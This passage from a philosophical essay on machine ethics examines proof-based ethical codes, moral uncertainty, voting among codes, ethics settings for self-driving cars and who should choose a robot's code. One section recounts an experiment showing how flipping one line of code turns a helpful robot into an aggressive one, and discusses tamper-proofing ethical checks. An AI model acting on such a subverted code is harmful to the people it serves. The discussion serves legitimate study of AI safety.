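The overseers could also use a logic that tolerates conflicting duties. The contradiction over Elsa would then no longer make it permissible to switch off ventilators, but the robot would still have incompatible duties about her dose. It would have to consult its overseers, and Elsa would be in pain until they replied.

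### A proof for a cruel code

Elsa's blended code was inconsistent even though the overseers who wrote it meant well, and a cruel code can easily be consistent. Suppose a private clinic gives its robots a rule that they may disconnect any patient whose bill is more than 30 days overdue, and its records show Tomás's bill is 31 days overdue. The prover applies the rule to him and derives, by modus ponens, that disconnecting him is permissible.

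The record is accurate, and a proof checker would accept every line. The clinic and a good hospital using the same method could both truthfully advertise that their robots perform only actions they can prove permissible under a code their overseers chose.

The Rensselaer group wants more than this. In the paper on mass shootings, Bringsjord and colleagues say they aim for ethical rather than merely legal correctness partly because some local laws may depart wildly from standard Western ethical theories. But a government with such laws can load them into the same prover. The designers could build in a ban on killing patients that no overseer can remove. This would stop the clinic, but the method would then be neutral only among codes that include the ban.

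### Changing one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily a helpful robot can be turned into a harmful one. They placed two humanoid robots in an arena with two "buttons" marked on the floor, one of which was correct in each trial. One robot played a human who didn't know which button was correct and walked towards one of them. The other played the human's assistant and knew which button was correct.

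About once a second, the assistant's software considered five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the "human" would go wherever the assistant pointed. It then scored how good that outcome was for her, using her final distance *d* from the wrong button:

q_human = 1 / (1 + e^(-10(d - 0.25)))

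With distances in metres, the score is about 0.08 if she stands on the wrong button and very nearly 1 if she is a metre away. The software calculated q_robot in the same way from the assistant's own position. A single line of code then determined which score counted, and the robot carried out the action with the highest score if the scores differed enough. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of that line:

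| Version | Score used | If the "human" heads for the correct button | If she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q_human | doesn't interfere | points to the correct button |
| Competitive | q_robot | goes to the correct button itself | goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | -q_human | points to the wrong button | does nothing |

The aggressive robot gained nothing by misleading her. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that people can always build an unethical robot by exploiting the abilities an ethical one needs. They consider having robots authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check, but they doubt this would deter determined designers or hackers. They therefore call for governance backed by legislation.

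The experiment was small and involved no theorem prover. Its designers had full access to the code, so it doesn't show that an outsider could make the same change. The "human" was also a machine that followed every hint, whereas a person might stop trusting the assistant after losing once or twice.

Even so, the result applies well to a proof-based robot with a utilitarian code. Its software keeps knowledge about the world separate from the rule for judging actions, a separation that code-neutrality encourages. In the act-utilitarian axioms for the robot in the block of flats, somebody could make the option with the *lowest* utility obligatory by changing ">" to "<". The robot would then use its table of what residents liked to make them miserable.

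A list of prohibitions is harder to reverse, because turning the ban on theft into a duty to steal leaves the ban on lying in place. The list also requires less knowledge that somebody could misuse, since a robot can recognise a theft without knowing which possessions its owner would miss most. Requiring a proof of permissibility also gives some protection against accidents, because deleting a permission would normally stop the robot from acting, but it gives none against a person who carefully writes a harmful permission.

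Building the ethical checks into the operating system, as the Rensselaer group proposes, helps prevent tampering, because rogue software could interfere with checks at a higher level. The paper on mass shootings goes further and suggests building the checks into hardware that nobody can alter. But such hardware would protect a bad code, such as the clinic's rule about unpaid bills, as securely as a good one. It would also remove one benefit of a replaceable code, which is that overseers can correct mistakes they find in it. If the designers allow updates, the robot's safety depends on who can make them.

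### Is misuse an objection to the tool?

Defenders of the method can reply that people can misuse any tool. A pharmacist's scales weigh poison as accurately as medicine, but if someone uses them to commit murder, we blame the person. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves call robots "simply tools of various kinds" and hold humans responsible for making them behave well.

This is a good reply to the objection that a neutral prover is a bad thing to build. It does less to justify calling the resulting robots "ethically correct", because nobody takes a reading from scales as moral approval. The clinic's certificate would be less misleading if it named the code and the facts, as in "permissible under our billing code, given today's payment records".

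An explicit code also makes wrongdoing easier to find. An inspector can read the clinic's rule in a single line. If the clinic had trained a neural network on its past decisions, the same policy might be spread across millions of numbers, and the inspector would have to infer it from the robots' behaviour. With a written code, she can add an imaginary patient who wants to live but can't pay, and use the prover to check whether the code permits the robots to disconnect him.

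Some codes would be harder for her to examine, because a utilitarian clinic could get a similar result from one low weight in a table of thousands of numbers. She would also need the clinic to hand over its axioms, and she would need a way to confirm that its robots were using them.

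## Can proof, or the machine itself, settle which code is right?

The inspector can use a prover to find out what the clinic's code permits, but not whether it is wrong to disconnect patients who can't pay. Bringsjord's method leaves that judgement to whoever writes the axioms. Some philosophers have tried to settle the question by deriving a code from premises that nobody can consistently reject.

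### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that even the clinic's owner had to accept a principle that condemns his rule, simply because he acts for purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument, which Gewirth first published in 1978. Any agent can go through it in the first person:

1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
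2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
3. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
4. So other people ought not to interfere with them, which means that I have a right to them.
5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent has the same right.

In step 1, "good" means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards his burglary as good. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour through unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, and things that help people achieve more, such as education and self-esteem. Gewirth concluded that everyone ought to respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect, as well as their own. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency.

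Gewirth tries to get around "Hume's Law", the rule that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is", by starting from value judgements that agents already make rather than from bare facts about them. So his argument shows at most that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights. He thought this was enough in practice, because we have no better guide to what we ought to do than what we must rationally accept.

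Few philosophers are convinced by the argument. Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending it, concedes in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that it has met "widespread scepticism".

Step 4 is the hardest to accept. A chess player needs her opponent to overlook a threat, but she doesn't think he *ought* to overlook it. The clinic's owner could say that he needs his freedom and will fight anyone who threatens it, without claiming that others have a duty to leave him alone. He could even grant that Tomás, the patient with the overdue bill, has equally good reason to fight back. A defender of Gewirth can reply that a player who loses at chess can still pursue other purposes, whereas an agent without freedom and well-being can't, so no agent can accept losing them. But an agent can find that loss unacceptable without thinking that other people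 have a duty to prevent it.

### What the software checked

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller turned Gewirth's argument into a proof that a machine can check. Their first version, *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), shows that each agent must claim the rights for herself. In April 2019 they added a stronger version, in which each agent must accept that every agent has those rights.

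Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) describe the method in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*. They used Isabelle and the logic of Carmo and Jones, both of which Singh later used for Kant's test. They also added a way to represent the word "I", whose reference depends on the speaker. A standard laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

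Gewirth's stated premises were not enough to complete the proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add several others, including these:

| Added premise | In English |
|---|---|
| Agency | If someone is an agent, being one is essential to who they are. |
| Seeking the good | If something is possible, then it ought to be so, given that it is necessarily good for some agent. |
| "Ought implies ought to can" | If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. |
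| Interference | Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it is not actually possible. |

They describe the problems they fixed as minor, but the premise about seeking the good does much of the work in the disputed step 4. Slightly simplified, it is:

◇φ → O(φ | □Good(a, φ)), for every agent *a* and every state of affairs φ

Here ◇ means "it is possible that", □ means roughly "it is true by definition that", and O(φ | ψ) means that φ ought to be so, given ψ. The formula covers every agent *a*, and although the goodness is relative to *a*, the obligation is not relative to anyone. If the clinic's owner accepts it, he has already accepted that Tomás's freedom and well-being ought to be secured, given that they are necessarily good for Tomás, so an egoist would reject the formula.

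In their comments on the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write that the step from "I" to everyone uses only logic, not a universal moral principle. This is true of the step, but the added premise looks very much like such a principle. They call it the weakest premise they could find and restrict it to things that an agent regards as good almost by definition.

The premise about interference is also odd. If a landslide traps a hiker and makes her freedom impossible, the premise implies that somebody is interfering with it. A one-way version, on which interference makes something impossible but other causes can too, would be more plausible. But the proof needs both directions, because one line replaces "her freedom and well-being are possible" with "nobody interferes with them" inside an obligation.

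Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, confirmed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with one individual and two possible worlds. The clinic's rule about unpaid bills would also pass a consistency check.

A checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they are not defending Gewirth's theory, but their work makes disagreement about it easier to locate. Anyone who accepts the logic but rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the listed premises, so a long dispute about a book can narrow to one or two formulas.

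Overseers who accepted every premise would still need more axioms before a robot could use the principle, because the formalization treats "has freedom and well-being" as a single undefined property. Elsa, the dying patient in severe pain, needs both relief and more time alive, and the theorem doesn't determine which dose respects her rights. Someone would have to decide what well-being includes and which parts of it matter most.

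### Principles from the coherence of reasons

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) also try to derive ethics from what it is to act. They were dissatisfied with MedEthEx and EthEl, the medical systems that score and weigh duties, because Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson relied on ethicists' intuitions when designing them. Hooker and Kim cite evidence that ethicists' intuitions are not much different from other people's. Intuitions also give no clear answer when ethicists disagree.

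The scores also cause trouble when many people stand to benefit. Suppose a company can benefit 10,000 shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison. To forbid this, the system has to score the violation of her autonomy at -10,001. With only one shareholder, -2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

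They start instead from the idea that every action has reasons, so that an agent's plan has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They then assume the "universality of reason": if you take certain reasons to justify your action, you must take them to justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. From this they derive three principles:

- **Generalization.** You must be able to rationally believe that your reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons acted as you do. A thief who takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test, because shops would lock up their watches if everyone did the same.
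- **Joint autonomy.** You must not adopt a plan that you are rationally bound to believe interferes with other people's plans. Pulling a man back from an empty road violates his autonomy. Pulling him out of the path of a car he hasn't noticed does not, because he planned to cross only if no cars were coming.
- **Utility.** Among the plans that pass both tests, you must choose one that you can rationally believe produces the most utility.

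Hooker and Kim also have an answer to Singh's liar, who wrote his own name into his maxim to get it past Kant's test. They require a plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. An ambulance driver might say he uses his siren only when late for an appointment with his boss. If he would also use it to collect his children on time, his real plan is to use it whenever it is important not to be late. That plan fails, because the city would crack down if every driver adopted it. Similarly, the liar can't include his name unless he would stop lying if he were called something else. People still have to work out an agent's real reasons, because the method doesn't automate this.

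Hooker and Kim's principles can reverse a verdict. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses medicine that would make her more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons, following two biomedical ethicists, assume that it should not, out of respect for her autonomy. Hooker and Kim argue that she may prefer that the supervisor not know, but a preference is not a plan of action, so notifying does not interfere with anything she is going to do. Since notifying also produces more utility, their principles favour it.

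They claim to have removed any reliance on moral intuition, leaving people to judge "only in matters of fact". But in defining autonomy, they take a position on a moral question, namely whether respecting someone's autonomy includes keeping her secrets. The utility principle also requires someone to specify what is valuable for its own sake.

The appeal to the universality of reason has the same weakness as Gewirth's step 4. A later paper, *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), argues that if you interfere with someone's plans for certain reasons, that person could have the same reasons to interfere with yours. It concludes that you would be endorsing interference with your own plans and contradicting yourself. But a chess player can accept that her opponent has good reason to wreck her plans and consistently try to stop him.

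### Why observation is not enough

The 2021 paper's main argument doesn't depend on these three principles. Kim and colleagues argue that a machine could not learn ethics only by observing people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users. When some of them sent it racist messages, it replied in kind, but the fact that people write such messages doesn't imply that anyone ought to.

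Designers could derive a machine's principles from human values by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever they are, but they would then have to justify that premise. Kim and colleagues conclude that machines need "independently justified" principles, supported by ethical theory rather than by what people happen to do or prefer.

Observation still has a role, because each principle yields a "test proposition" that must be true for an action to be ethical. For the watch thief, the test proposition is that he could still get away with stealing if everyone in his position stole. Interviews with shop owners could help show whether that is true.

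This is a good argument for giving a robot written principles, and Kim and colleagues see Bringsjord's work as complementary to theirs. But the argument shows only that a code needs a justification, not which codes have one. Kim and colleagues say they will not defend their own three principles in the paper, and refer readers to other work. They also mention that a rational agent might maximise the utility of the worst-off person instead of the total. Suppose one staff rota gives two patients utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher total, 10 to 8, but the second is better for the worst-off patient. Kim and colleagues use the total partly to keep their exposition simple, but a hospital would need a moral reason for its choice.

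### Software that reasons about moral reasoning

A more modest proposal is to let software reject bad candidates. The Dutch philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst calls this "computational meta-ethics". He sketched a robot that starts with a fixed set of axioms about obligation, which the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published in 1926, and tries combining them with seven different logics. Theorem provers and model finders then test each combination against four formulas:

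| Formula | Meaning | Should it be provable? |
|---|---|---|
| A → ○A | Whatever is so ought to be so. | no |
| ○A → A | Whatever ought to be so is so. | no |
| ○(A ∨ B) → (○A ∨ ○B) | If one of two things ought to be so, then a particular one of them ought to be. | no |
| ○A → ¬○¬A | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. | yes |

The software rejected six of the seven logics. The first logic made all four formulas provable, so Mally's axioms implied that whatever happens ought to happen. Another had the same fault, but the prover needed several hours to find it, and the proofs ran to about a hundred lines that few people would have found by hand.

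The logic that passed, KR, consists of a logic called R plus one axiom, that a contradiction implies everything. In R, an "if ... then" statement requires a real connection between its two parts. R failed only because the fourth formula is not provable in it.

That formula is axiom A3, which Marcus rejected because she believed in real dilemmas. If she changed "yes" to "no" in the last row, the same software would reject KR and accept R. Lokhorst also suggests testing that no purely factual statement implies an obligation or the absence of one. Of the seven candidates, only R passes this test, so if we added the test to the original four, the software would reject every candidate.

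Overseers could test ethical codes the same way, by listing unwanted theorems such as "it is permissible to disconnect a patient who wants to live". But the clinic's owner would leave that theorem off his list. Without such a list, the software can check for consistency, which rules out very few codes.

The search may also never end, because R and KR are undecidable. Lokhorst's software settled all four formulas, but he notes that endless indecision would be fatal for a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield.

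### Acting on several codes at once

If neither proof nor testing identifies the correct code, overseers could have the robot take their uncertainty into account. Bogosian (2017) argues in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* that designers should respond to persistent disagreement by making machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend treating uncertainty about moral theories much like uncertainty about facts, where the theories are comparable. We give each theory a credence, meaning a degree of belief that it is correct, and choose the option with the highest average value, weighted by those credences.

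Suppose Elsa's overseers consider three codes. The utilitarian code scores the doses as before. The second code forbids hastening death. The third is a divine-command code that says to keep dying patients clear-headed, which only the low dose does. In the last two rows, -1 marks a violation:

| Code | Credence | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 50% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
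| Do not hasten death | 30% | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Keep the dying clear-headed | 20% | 0 | -1 | -1 |

Before we can average these scores, we need to know how many utilitarian units a violation is worth. If we call that number *k*, the expected values are:

- Low: 0.5 × 4 = 2
- Medium: 0.5 × 7 - 0.2*k* = 3.5 - 0.2*k*
- High: 0.5 × 9 - 0.3*k* - 0.2*k* = 4.5 - 0.5*k*

| *k* | Low | Medium | High | Choice |
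|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | high |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | medium |
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 | -0.5 | low |

With the same credences, each dose wins for some value of *k*. None of the three codes gives a value for *k*, since the utilitarian code does not count violations and the other two do not measure relief. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies the idea to machines that learn from rewards, acknowledges that it is often unclear how to create a shared scale. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), Nick Bostrom raised the related problem that, under many moral theories, we should not always maximise expected utility. If the ban on hastening death is absolute, no finite *k* can represent it. But if *k* is infinite, even a 1% credence in the ban rules out the high dose.

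Instead of choosing *k*, we could rescale each code so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, but then adding an option that no sensible overseer would choose could change the robot's choice. With the original three doses, the medium dose has an expected value of 0.6 and the other two have 0.5. Suppose the robot could also give Elsa no painkiller, which the utilitarian code scores at -11 and the other two codes allow. After rescaling, the expected values are 0.875 for the low dose, 0.75 for the medium dose, and 0.5 for each remaining option, so the robot switches from the medium dose to the low one.

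MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise the variance of the theories' scores, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If we calculate the variance over only the listed options, adding the option of no painkiller also changes this method's choice from medium to low.

A robot could avoid scales by following the most credible code. With these credences, it gives the high dose whatever *k* is. It would do the same if the credences were 34%, 33% and 33%, even though the overseers would then be 66% confident that the high dose was wrong.

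The result also depends on how we count codes. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* distinguishes total utilitarians, who care about the sum of well-being, from average utilitarians, who care about the average. They disagree about whether to settle another planet with slightly less happy people, but they can agree about Elsa. If the overseers split their 50% equally between these two views, each gets 25%. The ban on hastening death is then the most credible code, at 30%, and the robot can no longer give the high dose.

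The credences also need a source. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) proposes representing society's moral differences as a small number of classes of people with distinct moral preferences. This could give a robot a fair picture of what people think, but a population that is half utilitarian doesn't imply a 50% chance that utilitarianism is correct. To use population shares as credences, the overseers would need another premise explaining why popularity is evidence of moral truth.

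### Putting the codes to a vote

Overseers who don't want to compare scales could use only each code's ranking of the options, as in an election. Suppose they consider the three codes equally credible and complete each code's ranking of the doses. The utilitarian code ranks high first, then medium, then low. The ban on hastening death ranks medium first, then low, then high. The divine-command code ranks low first, then high, then medium, because it is better for Elsa to sleep than to lie awake confused. Two of the three codes rank high above medium, two rank medium above low, and two rank low above high. Whichever dose the robot chooses, a majority of the codes ranks another dose above it.

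This is an old problem in voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few reasonable conditions, including that no single voter always gets their way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend a points system called the Borda count for theories that provide only rankings. The Borda count violates one of Arrow's other conditions, and in Elsa's case it produces a three-way tie.

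In their paper on the drone strike, Bringsjord and colleagues expect critics to object that Arrow's theorem makes their adjudicator program impossible. They reply that the theorem applies only if the agents submit nothing but preferences to an overseer that isn't a dictator. Their agents also submit arguments, which the adjudicator weighs by strength, so they are happy to call the adjudicator a "philosopher king". They give a similar reply to later theorems about combining true-or-false judgements.

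The reply is reasonable for reports about who is inside a building, because better radar can make one report more credible than another. It doesn't help choose between codes, because the adjudicator in that example judges every report under the same principle, the doctrine of double effect. Suppose one agent submits a proof from the utilitarian code that Elsa should get the high dose, and another submits a proof from the ban on hastening death that she should not. Both proofs are valid, and the agents agree on the facts. The adjudicator could prefer one proof only if someone had already specified how much weight each code gets.

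## Who should choose the code?

Somebody has to choose the code for a robot that runs on only one, or set the weights for an adjudicator that weighs proofs from rival codes. Even if no argument can establish which code is correct, we can ask who has the authority to decide. The two questions are separate because a decision can be binding without being correct, as a referee's mistaken ruling is for the players. The main candidates are the robot's overseers, its users, the state and its developers.

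### The overseers

In the 2006 method, overseers choose the code, and the robot stops and consults them when its software doesn't reach a verdict. Bringsjord and colleagues expect "on-the-ground ethicists" to develop rules for particular applications. They don't say who appoints the overseers or who the overseers answer to.

The best argument for letting people close to the work choose the code is that they know things a distant legislature doesn't, such as which alarms on a ward are usually false. They are also there to change a rule if it works badly.

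Bringsjord's slides give a different reason for consulting humans: "machines are such dim reasoners". This reason covers only some of the cases in which a prover reaches no verdict. Sometimes the answer follows from the code but the prover hasn't found the proof. A skilled logician can then help, and a better prover could eventually replace her. In other cases the code contains no answer. If it has no rule about whether a robot may tell a patient's daughter his diagnosis, for example, no amount of reasoning will derive one, so the overseers who answer the robot's call have to make a new rule. They need authority as well as skill to do that, and at night the person with the authority may be whoever is on duty.

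The main objection is that patients have no say in who chooses the code they have to live under. The owner of the clinic that disconnects patients with unpaid bills could appoint himself its only overseer, and nothing in the method would stop him. A regulator could require clinics to publish their codes and include patients among the overseers. That would help, but it would also give the regulator part of the authority to choose the code.

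A team of overseers needs a way to combine its members' views, too. Suppose three overseers vote on whether a robot ought to respect a patient's refusal of treatment:

| Overseer | If she is competent, the robot ought to respect her refusal | She is competent | The robot ought to respect her refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
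| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each overseer's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. If a programmer loaded all three majority answers as axioms in classical logic, the robot could prove any action permissible. The team could instead vote only on the first two statements and let the prover derive the third. The robot would then have to respect the refusal, although two of the three overseers think it has no such duty.

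### A knob for the passenger

Another option is to let the user choose. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control with three settings that sets how a self-driving car acts when it can't avoid killing someone. The altruistic setting puts other people's lives before the passenger's, the egoistic setting does the reverse, and the impartial setting gives all lives equal importance.

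Contissa and colleagues defend the knob partly on legal grounds. A human driver who kills pedestrians when that is the only way to save her own life may have a defence of necessity. A programmer who sets a car in advance to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger isn't in danger, and they doubt that any legal system would accept this choice. With the knob, the passenger makes the choice and takes responsibility for it. The necessity defence may then protect her from criminal punishment, though she might still have to pay compensation and a higher insurance premium.

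They also describe a continuous version for cases where the outcome is uncertain. The passenger gives her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and a pedestrian's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the risk of death and chooses the action with the lower result. Here, swerving endangers only the passenger and going straight endangers only the pedestrian:

| Weight of passenger's life | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Score for swerving | Score for going straight | Choice |
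|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | go straight |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | swerve |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | go straight |

In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and they leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They think that if the knob offered illegal settings, the manufacturer would be liable as well as the passenger.

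So the passenger chooses only how much her own life counts, and only within limits set by others. If her life is not at risk and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths. A human driver could justify staying on course by arguing that killing someone is worse than letting people die. Contissa and colleagues think this justification fails when somebody chooses the car's behaviour in advance. A passenger who disagrees cannot set the knob to reflect her view.

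The designers must also decide how to combine risks to different people. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. Going straight minimises expected deaths (0.9 rather than 1.8). Derek Leben has proposed a rule, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, that protects whoever would be worst off. Under this rule the car swerves, because 60% is less than 90%. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. They argue that someone who didn't know which of the four people she would be should prefer the car to go straight, which gives her a 22.5% chance of dying instead of 45%. This is a reasonable argument against Leben, but designers who build its conclusion into the car settle a dispute between ethical theories before the passenger can set the knob.

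### One setting for everyone?

Letting passengers choose a car's ethics setting gives pedestrians no say, which is an obvious objection. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that even the passengers would be better off with a mandatory setting, because individual settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if they all act selfishly than if they all cooperate.

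In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people and two cars, in which each person is equally likely to be in either car. The result is 1 under a mandatory setting and 1.5 if everyone chooses a selfish setting. These numbers match the expected deaths if we assume that two people are in one car and one is in the other, only one car can be saved, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose software determines the outcome. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both are selfish, the car whose software determines the outcome is saved, so one or two people die with equal probability, for an average of 1.5.

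The slides also follow a driver called Johanna, who has to choose her own setting. On the same assumptions, and if her setting controls whichever car she is in, her chance of dying in such an accident is:

| Johanna's setting | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

For example, if only Johanna is selfish, she is safe whenever her car decides. When the other car decides, she dies only if she is travelling alone, which has a probability of 1/3. Her overall risk is therefore half of 1/3, or 1/6.

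The selfish setting lowers Johanna's risk by 1/6 whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 1/2, whereas it would be 1/3 if everyone's car minimised deaths. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting is in everyone's interest, even though it would sometimes require a car to sacrifice its own passenger.

The argument is weaker for people who know they will usually travel alone. In the example, someone who is always the lone passenger is certain to die under the mandatory setting but has a 1/2 chance of surviving if everyone is selfish. She might still benefit from the mandatory setting as a pedestrian, but the example doesn't show that she would.

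People might also reject the mandatory setting. According to Contissa and colleagues, 2015 surveys found that people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented by putting people off using them.

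*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* defends a third option, with neither personal nor mandatory settings. No one would have to rank lives, but engineers would still have to decide how a car brakes and steers in an emergency, and those decisions would affect who gets hurt.

### Robots that negotiate for their users

If several people have a stake in a decision, a robot could consider each person's moral preferences. In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) designed robots that do this by negotiating. Users grade statements such as "give precedence to elderly people" in an app, and can give different grades for different places, such as an airport and a hospital.

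In one example, two robots are each taking a passenger in a wheelchair to an airport lift that has room for only one of them. Alice has an injured leg, and Bob is elderly and late for his flight. Alice's grades are 2 for elderly people, 3 for injured people and 5 for people in an emergency. The negotiation runs as follows:

1. Bob's robot discloses that he is elderly. By Alice's grades, this scores 2 against 3 for her injury, so her robot refuses.
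2. Alice's robot discloses her injury, and Bob's robot refuses.
3. Bob's robot adds that he is about to miss his flight. By Alice's grades, he now scores 2 + 5 = 7, so her robot lets him go first.

Bob gets the lift because of Alice's values, so she has a reason to accept the result. The robots also disclose only one fact at a time, which protects their users' privacy. In trials with real robots, they agreed in more than 73% of scenarios, taking 0.67 seconds on average. When they can't agree, they use a default rule such as first come, first served.

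*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for a single robot that one user interrupts while it is helping another. The robot holds both users' profiles and negotiates on behalf of each in turn. In a simulation with ten fictional users, its decisions in all 90 cases matched answers that the researchers had worked out by hand. This shows that the software follows the profiles correctly, but the simulation did not test whether real users would find its decisions fair.

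Reichert and colleagues report that the outcome for each pair was the same whichever user interrupted, but their rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Chen has a small child with him and Dora is elderly. Chen grades elderly people 5 and small children 2, while Dora does the opposite, so each would rather give way to the other. The robot always starts with the interrupting user's offer, and the other user's profile accepts it if it scores higher than that user's own claim. If Dora interrupts, her age scores 5 against the child's 2 by Chen's grades, so she goes first. If Chen interrupts, he goes first, because Dora's grades reverse those scores.

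Users also have to express their views in terms that the designers supply. In the example profiles, a user can favour elderly people or parents with small children, but can't ask the robot to keep its promise to the first person it agreed to help. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that designers may unconsciously build in their own ethics when they choose these terms, and recommend involving ethicists or groups of users. They say that the system doesn't commit users to a single ethical theory, but they also say that utilitarianism inspired its method of adding up scores.

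In both systems, users' preferences apply only within the law, which no user can change. This reduces the harm users' preferences could do, but it leaves the most serious decisions to whoever makes the law.

### Rightful machines

In a large online experiment published in 2018, millions of people considered what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed. Most wanted it to kill one person instead of five. Most also preferred to spare the young over the old, women over men, people of high status over people of low status, and the fit over the overweight. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) argues that such preferences are largely irrelevant to what the car should do, and that designers should instead build machines that obey public law, provided the law meets a standard of justice.

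Wright bases this proposal on Kant's political philosophy. People are equally free, so nobody may impose their own moral judgement on others when their rights are in dispute. But people who live together can't avoid such disputes, so they need a public authority to define their rights, enforce them and settle conflicts. Its decisions take priority over anyone's private ethical views, which Wright calls the "priority of right".

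The law must still be one to which everyone could possibly consent. For example, Kant says that a law giving a certain class the hereditary privilege of ruling fails this test. A law can pass even if some people oppose it, because the test requires only that they could consent.

This gives a clear answer when somebody could stop a trolley by pushing a man in front of it. The law already forbids killing him, so even a person who thinks that pushing him would be ethical must not do it. A driver who must steer the trolley towards either five people or one is in a harder position, because she may have a legal duty not to kill the five and another not to kill the one. Wright argues that a state can't justly enforce both duties, since nobody could consent to being punished whatever they did. A legislature, court or other public authority must therefore change the law so that the duties no longer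 conflict. Either resolution can be just, as long as it respects everyone's basic rights and follows a fair procedure.

Wright therefore treats contradictions differently. Suppose one statute requires the punishment of anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor intentionally kills someone. Standard deontic logic cannot handle this conflict, and some weaker logics can but leave both duties in place. Wright wants a logic that presents the possible repairs, such as exempting minors from the first statute or excluding killings from the second, and requires someone with authority to choose. Wright recommends answer set programming for this purpose. Dyoub and colleagues also use it.

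The result may vary from place to place. In one example, five people are illegally crossing a motorway and a car can avoid them only by hitting a motorcyclist. Wright expects manufacturers to program the car to hit the motorcyclist if they are liable for every death regardless of fault, because one death costs less than five, and to hit the five if victims who were at fault can't recover damages. Wright considers both systems legitimate. But in this example the legislature has decided only who must pay for a death, and the manufacturer chooses whom the car hits by calculating which option is cheaper.

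Wright's proposal has an advantage over private overseers and passengers who set a knob, because voters can remove legislators, courts must give reasons, and pedestrians have the same legal rights as passengers. But the proposal doesn't avoid choosing a code, because the priority of right is itself a moral principle. An act utilitarian would break the law whenever doing so produced the most utility, so a machine that always obeys just laws can't run on an act-utilitarian code. Wright replies that any modern philosopher who believes in moral equality must accept some version of the principle, and cites John Stuart Mill and Rawls. If this is right, the principle has wide support, but it still excludes some theories.

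Someone also has to apply the standard of justice. If a state allowed clinics to disconnect patients who can't pay, a machine that followed local law would disconnect them. To make it refuse, its designers would have to decide that the patients couldn't possibly consent to such a law, which is a moral judgement about a law the state has already passed.

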